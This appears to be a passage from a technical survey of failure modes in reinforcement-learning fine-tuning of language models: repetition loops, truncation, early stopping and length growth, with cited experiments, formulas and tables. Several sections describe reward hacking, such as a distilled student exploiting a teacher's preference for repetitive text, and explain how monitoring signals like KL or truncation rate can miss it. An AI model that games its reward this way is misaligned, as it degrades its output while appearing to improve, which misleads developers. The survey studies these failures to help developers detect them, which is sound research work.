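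A judge that overlooks redundancy can have a milder effect. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model against a rubric raised its n-gram repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while a different training recipe lowered it to 7.52. A test designed to find loops could easily miss such a small increase. Learned reward models can fail much more badly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that even top-ranked reward models can give nonsense higher scores than good answers.

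Verma describes "repetition hacking", which arises when a weak KL penalty is combined with a shaped reward, one that gives credit for surface features as well as for a correct answer. In his account, KL rises as the text breaks down. He recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, a repetition penalty, and a reward that no longer gives credit for extra length. The pattern makes sense given how loops work, but it comes from one practitioner's small runs, so his timing of steps 50 to 150 is only a rough guide.

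### A sudden collapse in on-policy distillation

The most detailed record of repetition taking over a run comes from on-policy distillation, a close relative of RL. A student model writes responses, as a policy does in RL, and a teacher model scores every token in them. No one checks the final answer. The teacher's likelihood serves as the reward, and the advantage of each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

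where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is 0.47 and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.2, the advantage is −0.92 and the update makes it less likely.

Luo and colleagues ran this method on 13,000 mathematics problems with three student-teacher pairs. The student had 1.5 billion parameters in one pair and 7 billion in the other two. The teachers were two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. At each step, the student wrote four responses to each of 64 problems, and the researchers recorded how many of these responses hit the length limit and how many failed the compression test.

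At first, accuracy on a separate set of problems rose in all three runs, and the repetition rate stayed close to zero. About half of the smaller student's rollouts hit the length limit, compared with 23% for the larger student. Then, within about 30 steps, the repetition rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.6 and the truncation rate approached one. Both rates jumped on the separate problems at nearly the same step, and accuracy fell sharply.

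The repetition rate therefore showed the damage clearly but gave little or no advance warning. A developer who ran the test every 50 steps could find the run healthy at one check and ruined at the next. The compression test also flagged far fewer responses than hit the limit. The unflagged ones may have been long without looping, or their loops may have been too short to fill the window.

The teacher's scores help explain why the change was so abrupt. Repeated tokens had larger advantages than other tokens throughout training, but at first they were too rare to have much effect. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens and had four to nine times the average advantage of the rest. If a token's influence is proportional to its advantage, and both averages are positive, repeated tokens then accounted for 63% to 79% of the total influence. At one token in a thousand, they would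 have accounted for less than 1%. Each update made repeated tokens more common, which increased their share of the next update.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found that the teacher's bias was visible before training began. They took responses from the untrained student, a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, and ranked them by the average advantage that a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave them. The top-ranked responses were the longest and most repetitive, and almost none were correct. The teacher itself hardly ever wrote such text. After 100 rounds of training, the results on competition problems were as follows:

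| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Hit the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose in this run even as the text degenerated, because the student's accuracy was close to zero at the start. To see how the loops had affected accuracy, Cui and colleagues repeated the run but left every response that reached the length limit out of the update. The student began to degenerate, then recovered, and its average accuracy over four sets of problems was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% in the original run. Accuracy can therefore rise while a model is looping and still end up lower than it would have been if the model had recovered.

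Luo and colleagues mostly treat the failure as unstable training, while Cui and colleagues call it reward hacking. The second description fits better. In Cui and colleagues' failed run, the loss settled as smoothly as in a successful one, and the student followed the teacher's preferences more closely as its text got worse. In Luo and colleagues' runs, too, the average advantage jumped when the loops began. A developer watching only those curves might have thought that training was going well.

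### What carries over to other RL

Luo and colleagues point out that the token-by-token reward for repetition is specific to on-policy distillation. In GRPO with an answer checker, a repeated token gets no more reward than any other token in its response. A response that loops until it reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so it scores zero. If other responses in its group succeed, the update makes the loop less likely.

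The feedback between the policy and its training data does carry over, because in any RL run of this kind the policy generates the responses it learns from. If the reward favours repetition for any reason, loops can multiply in the same way. The ranking experiment also suggests that a developer could check for this before training by collecting some looping responses from the initial model and comparing their reward scores with those of ordinary responses. This could reveal the problem before it appears in the text.

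An answer checker also does not prevent repetition when every response in a group fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Verma reports that a model in this situation collapsed into 256 tokens of garbage while the reward stayed flat. He attributes this to the KL penalty, which was the only thing still acting on the model, and says that minimizing it led to a single repeated string. But an exact KL penalty would pull the policy back toward the reference model. His explanation works only if the KL estimate gives a biased gradient, as some common ones do, or if the reference model produces the same string. This kind of repetition is not reward hacking, because it earned no reward.

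### Why KL can miss a loop

Inside a repetition loop, the policy and the reference model may hardly differ. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes how KL is summed over token positions, so a repeated token adds very little if the reference model, given the same text, would also continue the loop.

For example, suppose a response begins with 1,000 tokens of normal reasoning with an average KL of 0.02 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. The policy then loops for 5,000 tokens, giving each repeated token a probability of 0.999, while the reference model gives it 0.99. Counting all other tokens as a single alternative, each position in the loop adds about 0.007 nats. The total rises to 54 nats, but the average per token falls from 0.02 to 0.009. On a chart of KL per token, the policy would appear to have moved closer to the reference model. The total wouldn't reveal the loop either, because a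 healthy response of 2,700 tokens would also total 54 nats.

The idea that KL can stay low inside loops is an inference from how models predict repeated text, but results from Luo and colleagues support it. When loops took over in their runs, both the student and the teacher gave the text much higher probability than before, and the teacher's log-probability rose more than the student's. The teacher is not the reference model, but its scores show that a loop can be easy for a model to predict even if the model rarely writes one.

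Cui and colleagues come closer to a direct measurement. They gave the trained student's responses to the initial student, which was also their reference model, and found that it assigned them high probability. This limits how large the KL can be, because

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] - H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's responses. Entropy is never negative, so the KL can't exceed the first term, which is small when the reference model finds the text likely. The measurement covers whole responses, though, and only 38% of the trained student's responses were severely repetitive. A more direct test would record the KL at each token inside the loops alone.

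KL can also be large in a loop if the comparison model would have stopped repeating. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) considers a teacher that has seen the correct answer and so has less reason to repeat itself. Suppose the policy continues the repetition with a probability of 0.95 and the teacher with a probability of only 0.2. The KL at that position is then at least 1.3 nats, hundreds of times more than in the earlier example. This argument is mathematical, and the paper says that its explanation of repetition still needs testing. It does show that KL detects a loop only when the comparison model is less likely to continue it, so a frozen copy of a model that already loops is a poor detector.

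Verma's report that KL rises during repetition hacking is compatible with this. The reference model may have assigned low probability to those loops, the responses may have grown longer, or the policy may have drifted in other ways before it began to loop. A rise in KL is therefore worth investigating, but a test for repetition is still needed when KL is steady.

For the same reason, a KL penalty may do little to stop a loop that has already formed. Cui and colleagues' run collapsed even with a small penalty. When Luo and colleagues added one to their smaller student's training, average accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 29.7%. Also mixing complete, correct solutions into the training data raised it to 35.7%. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when a model was rewarded for its own confidence, a KL penalty of 0.005, the minimum Verma recommends, only moderately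 reduced the collapse. Penalizing repetition directly may work better. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) reports steadier training with such a penalty, but penalizing repetition also makes the repetition rate less useful as a warning.

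## Responses that do not end, or end too early

A loop usually continues until the response reaches the length limit, but many responses that reach the limit contain no loop. Only the EOS token can end a response sooner, and the policy sets the probability of this token at every position. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that response length is therefore both an output of the policy and an influence on its training. The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that reach the limit without producing an EOS token. Some reports call it the clip ratio, but it is unrelated to the clipping of updates in PPO and GRPO.

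The truncation rate depends on the longest responses, so it can change much faster than the average length. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 4,000 chance of ending its response at each token, and the limit is 16,000 tokens. About 2% of its responses hit the limit. If the chance drops to 1 in 8,000, the average length rises from about 3,900 to 6,900 tokens, while the truncation rate rises from 2% to 14%. Halving the limit to 8,000 tokens instead would raise the truncation rate by the same amount without any change in the policy. Some developers change the limit during a run. ThinkPrune, a method that the same survey describes, lowers it each round and gives zero reward to longer responses, to teach the model to reason more briefly. A jump in truncation right after such a change is weak evidence of a fault.

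### Loops, unfinished reasoning and models that never learned to stop

Loops are the easiest cause of truncation to recognise, since a compression test finds most of the long ones. The truncation rate also jumped when repetition became dominant in Luo and colleagues' runs.

Other responses are on the way to a good answer but run out of tokens. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) measured how often this happens under a tight limit. The researchers took rollouts of up to 8,000 tokens from an untrained model, cut them at 4,000 and ran the answer checker again. A substantial fraction of the responses that now scored zero were incomplete rather than wrong. A policy can adapt to a length limit. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the limit at the start of training, but the rate soon fell and stayed low.

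Raising the token limit doesn't always reduce truncation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the truncation rate hardly changed. Most responses that reached the first limit also reached the second.

A model may also fail to stop because its earlier training never taught it to. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained base models to imitate worked solutions, without any RL. The solutions were complete and had at most 10,000 tokens, and the tests allowed 30,000. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen its training data once (one epoch) ended only 24% of its responses. With 32 epochs, the figure was 89%. Their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how much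 this matters. Each model below had the same number of training updates, with fewer examples repeated more often:

| Training | Responses that ended | Correct, out of all | Correct, out of those that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 51,200 examples | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 epochs, 12,800 examples | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 epochs, 3,200 examples | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy tripled, mostly because the model learned to end its responses. Among the responses that ended, accuracy stayed about the same. The one-epoch model may have finished mainly on easier questions, in which case reasoning also improved somewhat, although the last column doesn't show it.

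Failures like these exist before RL begins, and RL can fix them, so they are neither over-optimization nor training collapse. *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025) measured truncation on four sets of competition problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the models hit the length limit in 57% to 86% of responses. RL cut this to 1–6% for models trained on two of the training sets, but only to 45–49% for the model trained on a third set, and that model's response lengths kept fluctuating.

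A few extra samples can usually show why responses are reaching the length limit. The developer lets some truncated responses continue to twice the limit, and runs the reference model on the same prompts with the original limit. If many of the continued responses reach correct answers, the limit was too tight. If the reference model exceeds the limit just as often, the problem predates RL fine-tuning. The causes can overlap, since a model that fails to end its responses may eventually run out of new content and begin to loop.

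### What a cut-off answer does to the update

A truncated response usually scores zero or receives a penalty because the answer checker can't find a final answer in it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an influential variant of GRPO, warns that this adds noise to the reward because it can penalize sound reasoning for its length. Suppose two of four rollouts on a problem would reach the right answer if they finished. If both finish, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and each right answer gets an advantage of 1. If one of them is truncated and scores zero, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage becomes −0.58. The update then makes every token of that response less likely, including those in the correct steps.

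Such updates also teach the policy to write less. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning*, training under a short limit steadily reduced reasoning length, although the reward had no length term. But accuracy became volatile and then gradually declined. A falling truncation rate therefore does not prove that a run is healthy.

One remedy is overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the update. It removes the unfair punishment, but it also removes the reason to finish. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show mathematically how this can go wrong in PPO. If truncated responses score zero, the average reward on a prompt is

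$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(C)\;\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the event that the response ends before the limit, and $P(C)$ is its probability. Suppose the training program drops truncated responses from the updates of both the policy and the value model. The value model then learns to predict $b = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the average reward of finished responses only. Writing that average as a ratio and differentiating it gives

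$$\nabla\, \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)R(y)}{\sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid C\big]$$

The right-hand side is the policy's average update. Training therefore raises the average reward of finished responses, and the objective no longer includes $P(C)$. A policy that finishes 90% of its responses and gets half of those right has an overall accuracy of 45%. A policy that finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right scores higher on this objective, although its overall accuracy is only 8%.

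Zhou and colleagues saw this when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems, with 512 rollouts per step and a limit of 32,768 tokens. With filtering in both updates, the reward of finished responses rose, but the truncation rate approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. This resembles over-optimization because the quantity that training maximized improved while the policy did not, although the flaw was in the filter rather than the scoring. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly, which looks more like unstable training.

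Filtering only the policy's updates and letting the value model learn from every rollout worked best of the three options. The baseline is then the average over all responses. If finished responses score higher than that average, the update also pushes the policy to finish. When truncated responses score zero, this push gets stronger as truncation increases. Even this run had a spike in truncation and a drop in reward near step 160.

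The same argument may explain a failure with GRPO. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that excluded truncated responses from both the group average and the update. Accuracy on finished responses rose, but overall accuracy kept falling and truncation climbed steadily. The report suggests that the cause may have been a smaller effective batch, with fewer rollouts contributing to each update. But the baseline was the average reward of finished responses, as in the failed PPO run, so the policy had no direct incentive to finish. The final recipe omits this filtering.

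In *VL Norm* (2025), overlong filtering led to the longest responses of any method tested on an arithmetic task, probably because responses that exceeded the length limit were not penalized. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that filtering every truncated response from the training of a coding model made performance rise quickly and then decline. A more selective filter, which exempted a truncated response from the penalty only if it was not repetitive and its answer was not wrong, was more stable and ended with better performance. This filter treated loops and unfinished reasoning differently, whereas a single truncation rate counts them together.

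The benefit of filtering also depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model in four stages with rising limits. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and was harmful at 32,000. The researchers explain that penalties for truncation add less noise when the limit is high. A response that is still running at 32,000 tokens is also less likely to be good reasoning that needed slightly more tokens, so penalizing it may be appropriate.

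### Why the safe rate differs between recipes

The best-known figures for a dangerous truncation rate come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes, mostly on mathematics with an automatic checker. Their most reliable recipe, ScaleRL, combines a different loss function with several changes that steady training. They report the following truncation rates:

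| Run | Truncation rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less stable recipes, 768 rollouts per batch | 10–15% | Performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | Below 5% for over 90% of training | Stable |
| ScaleRL, batch size 2,048 | Occasionally near 7% | Stable |
| ScaleRL, limit of 34,000 tokens | Brief spike to about 4%, then below 2% | Stable |
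| ScaleRL on the larger Llama-4 Scout model | Below 2% throughout | Stable |

Khatri and colleagues call a high truncation rate a reliable warning of instability, and they found entropy a less dependable guide to performance. The failures look like training collapse rather than over-optimization, since the reward came from checking answers and performance fell. But the researchers don't report how many steps passed between the rise in truncation and the fall in performance, or how often a healthy run's truncation rate crossed 10%. The *PAEC* run began at about 10% and recovered, so whether the rate is rising or falling probably matters as much as its value.

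It's also unclear how far truncation caused the failures. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when truncation passed 10%, and they point to the smaller effective batch. But the number of lost rollouts seems too small to explain a collapse. Losing 15% of 768 rollouts leaves 653, which makes their average only about 8% noisier. ScaleRL also worked with a batch of 512, with a projected final pass rate of 0.605 on new problems, compared with 0.610 for 768. Which rollouts were lost may matter more, because long responses often come from hard problems.

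Truncation may also be a symptom of another fault. One variant of the starting recipe calculated the model's final layer at higher precision and could train for about 6,000 GPU-hours. Another used a different loss function and could train for about 7,000. Neither change targets length. The higher precision reduces the mismatch between sampling and training software. That mismatch can cause a collapse on its own, as it did in the paired runs with a 30-billion-parameter model.

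A 10% rate in these experiments is also more serious than it sounds, because the software interrupted long responses. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, it inserted a sentence saying that time was up, followed by a marker that ended the reasoning. Most responses that still reached the limit had therefore kept going after being told to finish. Without interruptions, a 10% rate could include many responses that would have ended after one such prompt. Interruptions can also keep the rate low even when the policy rarely stops reasoning by itself, so it would be sensible to log how often the software interrupts. Khatri and colleagues also tried replacing interruptions with a length penalty on correct answers, which started at 12,000 tokens and grew to a full point at 14,000, but this did not improve performance.

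*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a 196-billion-parameter model from the company StepFun, describes stable training at truncation rates of up to 20%. StepFun's developers argue that a reward of zero confuses an unfinished response with a failed one. They instead give a truncated response the value model's estimate of the reward it would have gone on to earn:

$$\hat{R} = \begin{cases} V(s_T) & \text{if the response is truncated} \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

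Here $s_T$ is the text up to the cut and $V$ is the value model. If the value model predicts 0.6 for a promising but unfinished solution, that solution gets 0.6. One that looks hopeless so far may get 0.05. The two can then affect the update differently, even though neither has an answer to check.

This method needs a value model, so a developer using ordinary GRPO would have to add one. If a certain kind of text, such as a loop, always runs to the length limit, no real outcome ever corrects the value model's estimate for it, and an estimate that is too high could keep rewarding the loop. The new reward rule was also only part of what kept StepFun's training stable, since the system discarded data for which the sampling and training software gave very different probabilities.

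StepFun's result still shows that 10% is not a universal limit. A suitable truncation threshold depends on the training recipe, including its batch size, length limit and method of scoring unfinished responses. A developer can set a more useful threshold by checking how high the truncation rate rose in earlier successful runs of the same recipe. If the length limit or scoring method changes, the developer has to set the threshold again from new runs.

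### Answers that stop too soon

Responses can also end too early. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to make a small chat model more helpful and less harmful. When training failed, the model suddenly refused to answer or replied in incomplete sentences. Average response length and reward both dropped. The drop in reward suggests training collapse rather than over-optimization.

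The short answers gave little warning, because they were a sign of the collapse itself. Lin and colleagues found a possible earlier sign in their training logs, where the value model's loss rose sharply either before the collapse or at the same time. They also found, across more than 20 runs, that a KL penalty coefficient below 0.05 made the model collapse before it reached its best reward. They responded to a collapse by going back to the policy from three iterations before the failure, starting a new value model and training it for one iteration before updating the policy again. Training still tended to collapse 10 to 20 iterations later, but by then the policy had reached a much higher reward. These settings date from 2023, but Zhou and colleagues still call the value model a major source of instability in PPO.

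A developer who monitors only the truncation rate would miss responses that end too early, because they never reach the length limit. Average length is a better sign, but it can also fall in a healthy run, as it did in *JustRL*. Unfinished sentences are a more specific sign, and a simple test can find responses that end with an EOS token but no closing punctuation.

The reward can also make answers too short. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studied this after a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7 during training. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and deducting up to 0.3 points for length. If every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest therefore scored best.

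Many GRPO programs discard groups in which every rollout has the same score, since those groups provide no training signal. Yu compared two versions of this filter. The first used the total score, so small differences in length kept all-wrong groups in the training data. Over 40 steps, average length fell from 266 tokens to 14, and accuracy fell from 0.716 to 0.160. The second used only the correctness of the answers, which removed those groups. Length rose from 271 tokens to 310, and accuracy from 0.714 to 0.763. Each version ran only once in this test, but a similar comparison with four runs of each gave average final accuracies of 0.040 for the first and 0.754 for the second.

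This case is hard to classify. At the start, the model answered 71.6% of the test questions correctly and could lose at most 0.3 points for length, so its average proxy reward was at least 0.416. By the end it was at most 0.160. Because the proxy reward fell along with accuracy, this was not over-optimization in the usual sense, and it could easily be mistaken for unstable training. But the updates followed the algorithm as specified. As in Wang's household game, dividing by the standard deviation turned tiny differences among failures into full-size advantages. When Yu removed that division, accuracy stayed at 71.8% even in the run without a filter.

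A developer who blamed the falling reward on unstable updates might lower the learning rate and leave the real fault in place. Sorting the wrong answers in each group by advantage would reveal the fault, because the shortest would be at the top.

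## Growing length

Average response length often rises during RL fine-tuning, well before many responses reach the length limit. The reward model may score long answers too highly, or the loss may penalize long wrong answers too lightly. But the policy may also have learned to reason at greater length and solve more problems, or training may be about to become unstable. Whether and how to intervene depends on the cause of the increase.

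### Reward models that favour long answers

Summaries and chat answers grew longer in many early experiments with RL from human feedback, and researchers mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain this growth in length explained. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models in three settings, each with its own reward model. They then grouped responses by length into 20-token buckets and compared each bucket's average reward before and after training.

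Suppose a reward model gives every 100-token answer a score of 0 and every 200-token answer a score of 1. If training turns all the 100-token answers into 200-token answers, the average reward rises by 1, but the gain within each bucket is zero. Length then explains the whole improvement. The actual results were:

| Setting | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after PPO | Win rate after training on length alone |
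|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human ratings | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, forum upvotes | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, automatically generated preferences | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same buckets. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, gave 15%. The technical answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by lengthening them.

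The win rates measure how often simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they came to a target length, regardless of content. This did about as well as the learned reward models.

The judges may also have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. For the general questions, picking the longest of eight samples from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The policy trained on length alone won 56% of the time with 118 tokens, so training must have changed more than the length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. The experiments show that length can account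 for most of a rise in proxy reward, but without human ratings they can't show whether the longer answers were worse.

The reward models favored longer responses much more strongly than the preference data did. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 63% of the training pairs, but the correlation between score and length was 0.55 to 0.72 when the researchers scored eight responses to the same prompt. The reward models' predictions had low confidence on most training pairs, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer response.

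Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: a KL coefficient three times as large, no updates from very long outputs, a length penalty and a rescaled reward. Length still rose above its starting point in every run that trained successfully, though often by much less than with standard PPO. For the general questions, it reached 120 to 128 tokens instead of 230. The reward was always lower than with standard PPO, and in some runs it didn't rise at all.

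They also tried three changes to the reward model or its data. Length rose in every successful run except one, in which they balanced the technical data so that the longer answer was preferred no more often than the shorter one. Average length then fell from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred the result to standard PPO 57% of the time. Balancing had much less effect on the conversation data, where the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. For the general questions, it left the reward model barely better than chance.

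These models were small by today's standards, but the test of the reward model is still useful and takes little compute. Before training, a developer can sample several responses per prompt from the reference model and check how strongly their scores correlate with length.

Controlling length doesn't necessarily stop over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter summarizer, the win rate still declined, and the correction may have made the decline worse. They also found that response length better predicted the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model when the model was small or was kept close to the reference model. They suspect that models with limited capacity, or limited freedom to move away from the reference model, rely more on simple features. They used DPO and related methods, and RL may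 behave differently. Still, a length correction may hide a useful warning sign without fixing the over-optimization.

A rule-based reward can also allow useless growth in response length. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, compares two format rules. Under one, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The other required an EOS token right after the final closing tag, which stopped the policy from adding junk after its answer.

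### How the loss can lengthen wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another source of growth in GRPO itself. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, a GRPO update follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t \le T_i}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}\,\log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and $T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens. Each token's weight is the advantage divided by the length of the response.

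Suppose one of four rollouts is right, so each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO divides this by the response's length, so each token gets a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one, ignoring the factor $1/G$, which is the same for both. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so the update is the same as if GRPO didn't divide by length and used these weights as the two answers' advantages, making the penalty for the long answer a tenth of the penalty for the short one.

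If the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer and can adjust each one separately, the log odds of the long answer over the short one rise in proportion to the difference:

$$-0.00058 - (-0.0058) \approx 0.0052$$

Without the length division, the difference is zero and the update doesn't favour either answer. For right answers, the division has the opposite effect and makes the update favour short ones. With an advantage of 1.73, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of 0.0173, compared with 0.0017 for a 1,000-token answer.

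The length division also weakens the penalty for degenerate text. *DAPO* reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that GRPO's averaging did too little to suppress them. Length and entropy then grew in an unhealthy way. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the length limit, and also stop dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. They call their version Dr. GRPO. The table shows the weights for the same two wrong answers, assuming 2,000 tokens in the whole group and a constant of 1,000 for Dr. GRPO:

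| Method | Each token of the 100-token answer | Each token of the 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.0058 | −0.00058 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| DAPO | −0.00029 | −0.00029 | −0.029 | −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.00025 | −0.00025 | −0.025 | −0.25 |

Both corrections give the tokens of the two answers equal weight. DAPO's formula keeps a small length effect between groups, because a token counts for less in a group with more tokens. Changing the loss raised DAPO's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition only from 41% to 42%, but the developers found that training was more stable and length grew more healthily.

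Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics. At first, length and reward rose together with both methods. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's responses kept growing. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it, so developers who use PPO have reason to check their code too.

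Researchers disagree about how much the length division matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect on GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so if right and wrong answers start with similar lengths, the pressure to shorten right answers should roughly cancel the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. Average length might hardly change, but right answers would get shorter and wrong ones longer.

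*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that wrong answers became much longer than right ones during GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. Some of that gap may exist because hard problems need longer answers and are more often answered wrongly. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides a more direct comparison between two versions of a simpler training method. The version that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers. A developer should therefore chart the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, using the same problems each time.

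Verma sensibly advises developers to suspect the loss if length creeps up while accuracy stays flat. But to remove the bias, he recommends averaging over each response first, as GRPO does. The calculation above shows that this averaging reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers, so his remedy could make the problem worse.

### Longer reasoning that helps

Some growth in response length reflects better reasoning. The DAPO model almost never checked its steps early in training. Later it began to reconsider and backtrack, and over the run its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from near zero to 50%. Longer responses also give the policy more chances to try complex reasoning, which training can reinforce if it works.

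Phrases such as "wait" or "let's check" are weak evidence that the extra length is useful. Liu and colleagues found them in DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, before any RL. R1-Zero used them more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO's division by response length caused some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. R1-Zero's accuracy still rose greatly, so useful and useless growth may have occurred in the same run.

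The DAPO developers judge whether a run is deteriorating by looking at both length and accuracy on held-out problems. They don't rely on the training reward, because its final value often had little correlation with held-out accuracy.

Penalizing length before finding the cause of the growth can be harmful. DAPO's penalty rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to 1 point at 20,480, which cancels the reward for a correct answer. Adding it raised AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%, but when *JustRL* added a similar penalty to its own recipe, accuracy levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% without it. Policy entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, from a normal range of 1.2 to 1.4. *JustRL* suggests that the penalty pushed the policy toward short answers before it had explored what worked.

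Lee and colleagues tried a milder approach, a bonus for short correct answers. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was almost the same as with ordinary GRPO, at 56.9% and 57.0%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%. A length penalty or bonus also makes length less useful as a warning, because training then directly favors short responses.

### A jump in length before training collapse

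The strongest evidence for length as an early warning comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*. They trained base models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with an automatic checker and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Average length was about 1,000 tokens at first, then jumped to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, near step 110 for the smaller model and step 90 for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out problems collapsed near step 300, about 190 steps after the jump.

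The collapse coincided with a growing mismatch between the probabilities that the sampling and training software assigned to the same text. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the gradient can grow with the square of response length. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two programs' next-token distributions, measured as total variation distance. Let $B$ be the largest gradient of any single token's log-probability, and $T$ the response length. At each position, the two distributions differ by at most $2\Delta$ when the absolute differences are added up over all tokens. The small differences also make the preceding text diverge, by at most $2t\Delta$ after $t$ tokens. With rewards of 0 or 1, summing over positions gives

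$$\|g_{\text{actual}} - g\| \le B\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(2\Delta + 2t\Delta) = B\Delta\,T(T+1) \le 2B\Delta\,T^2$$

where $g$ is the correct gradient and $g_{\text{actual}}$ is the one the software computes on average. When length triples, the bound rises ninefold, and when length quadruples, it rises sixteenfold.

This is a worst-case limit, so the actual error may be far smaller. The largest possible gradient also grows in proportion to length, so the bound on the error relative to that gradient rises only three- or fourfold. The bound also can't explain why collapse came so long after the jump. Zhang and colleagues think the weights need time to drift into a region where small numerical differences have large effects, but they haven't tested this directly.

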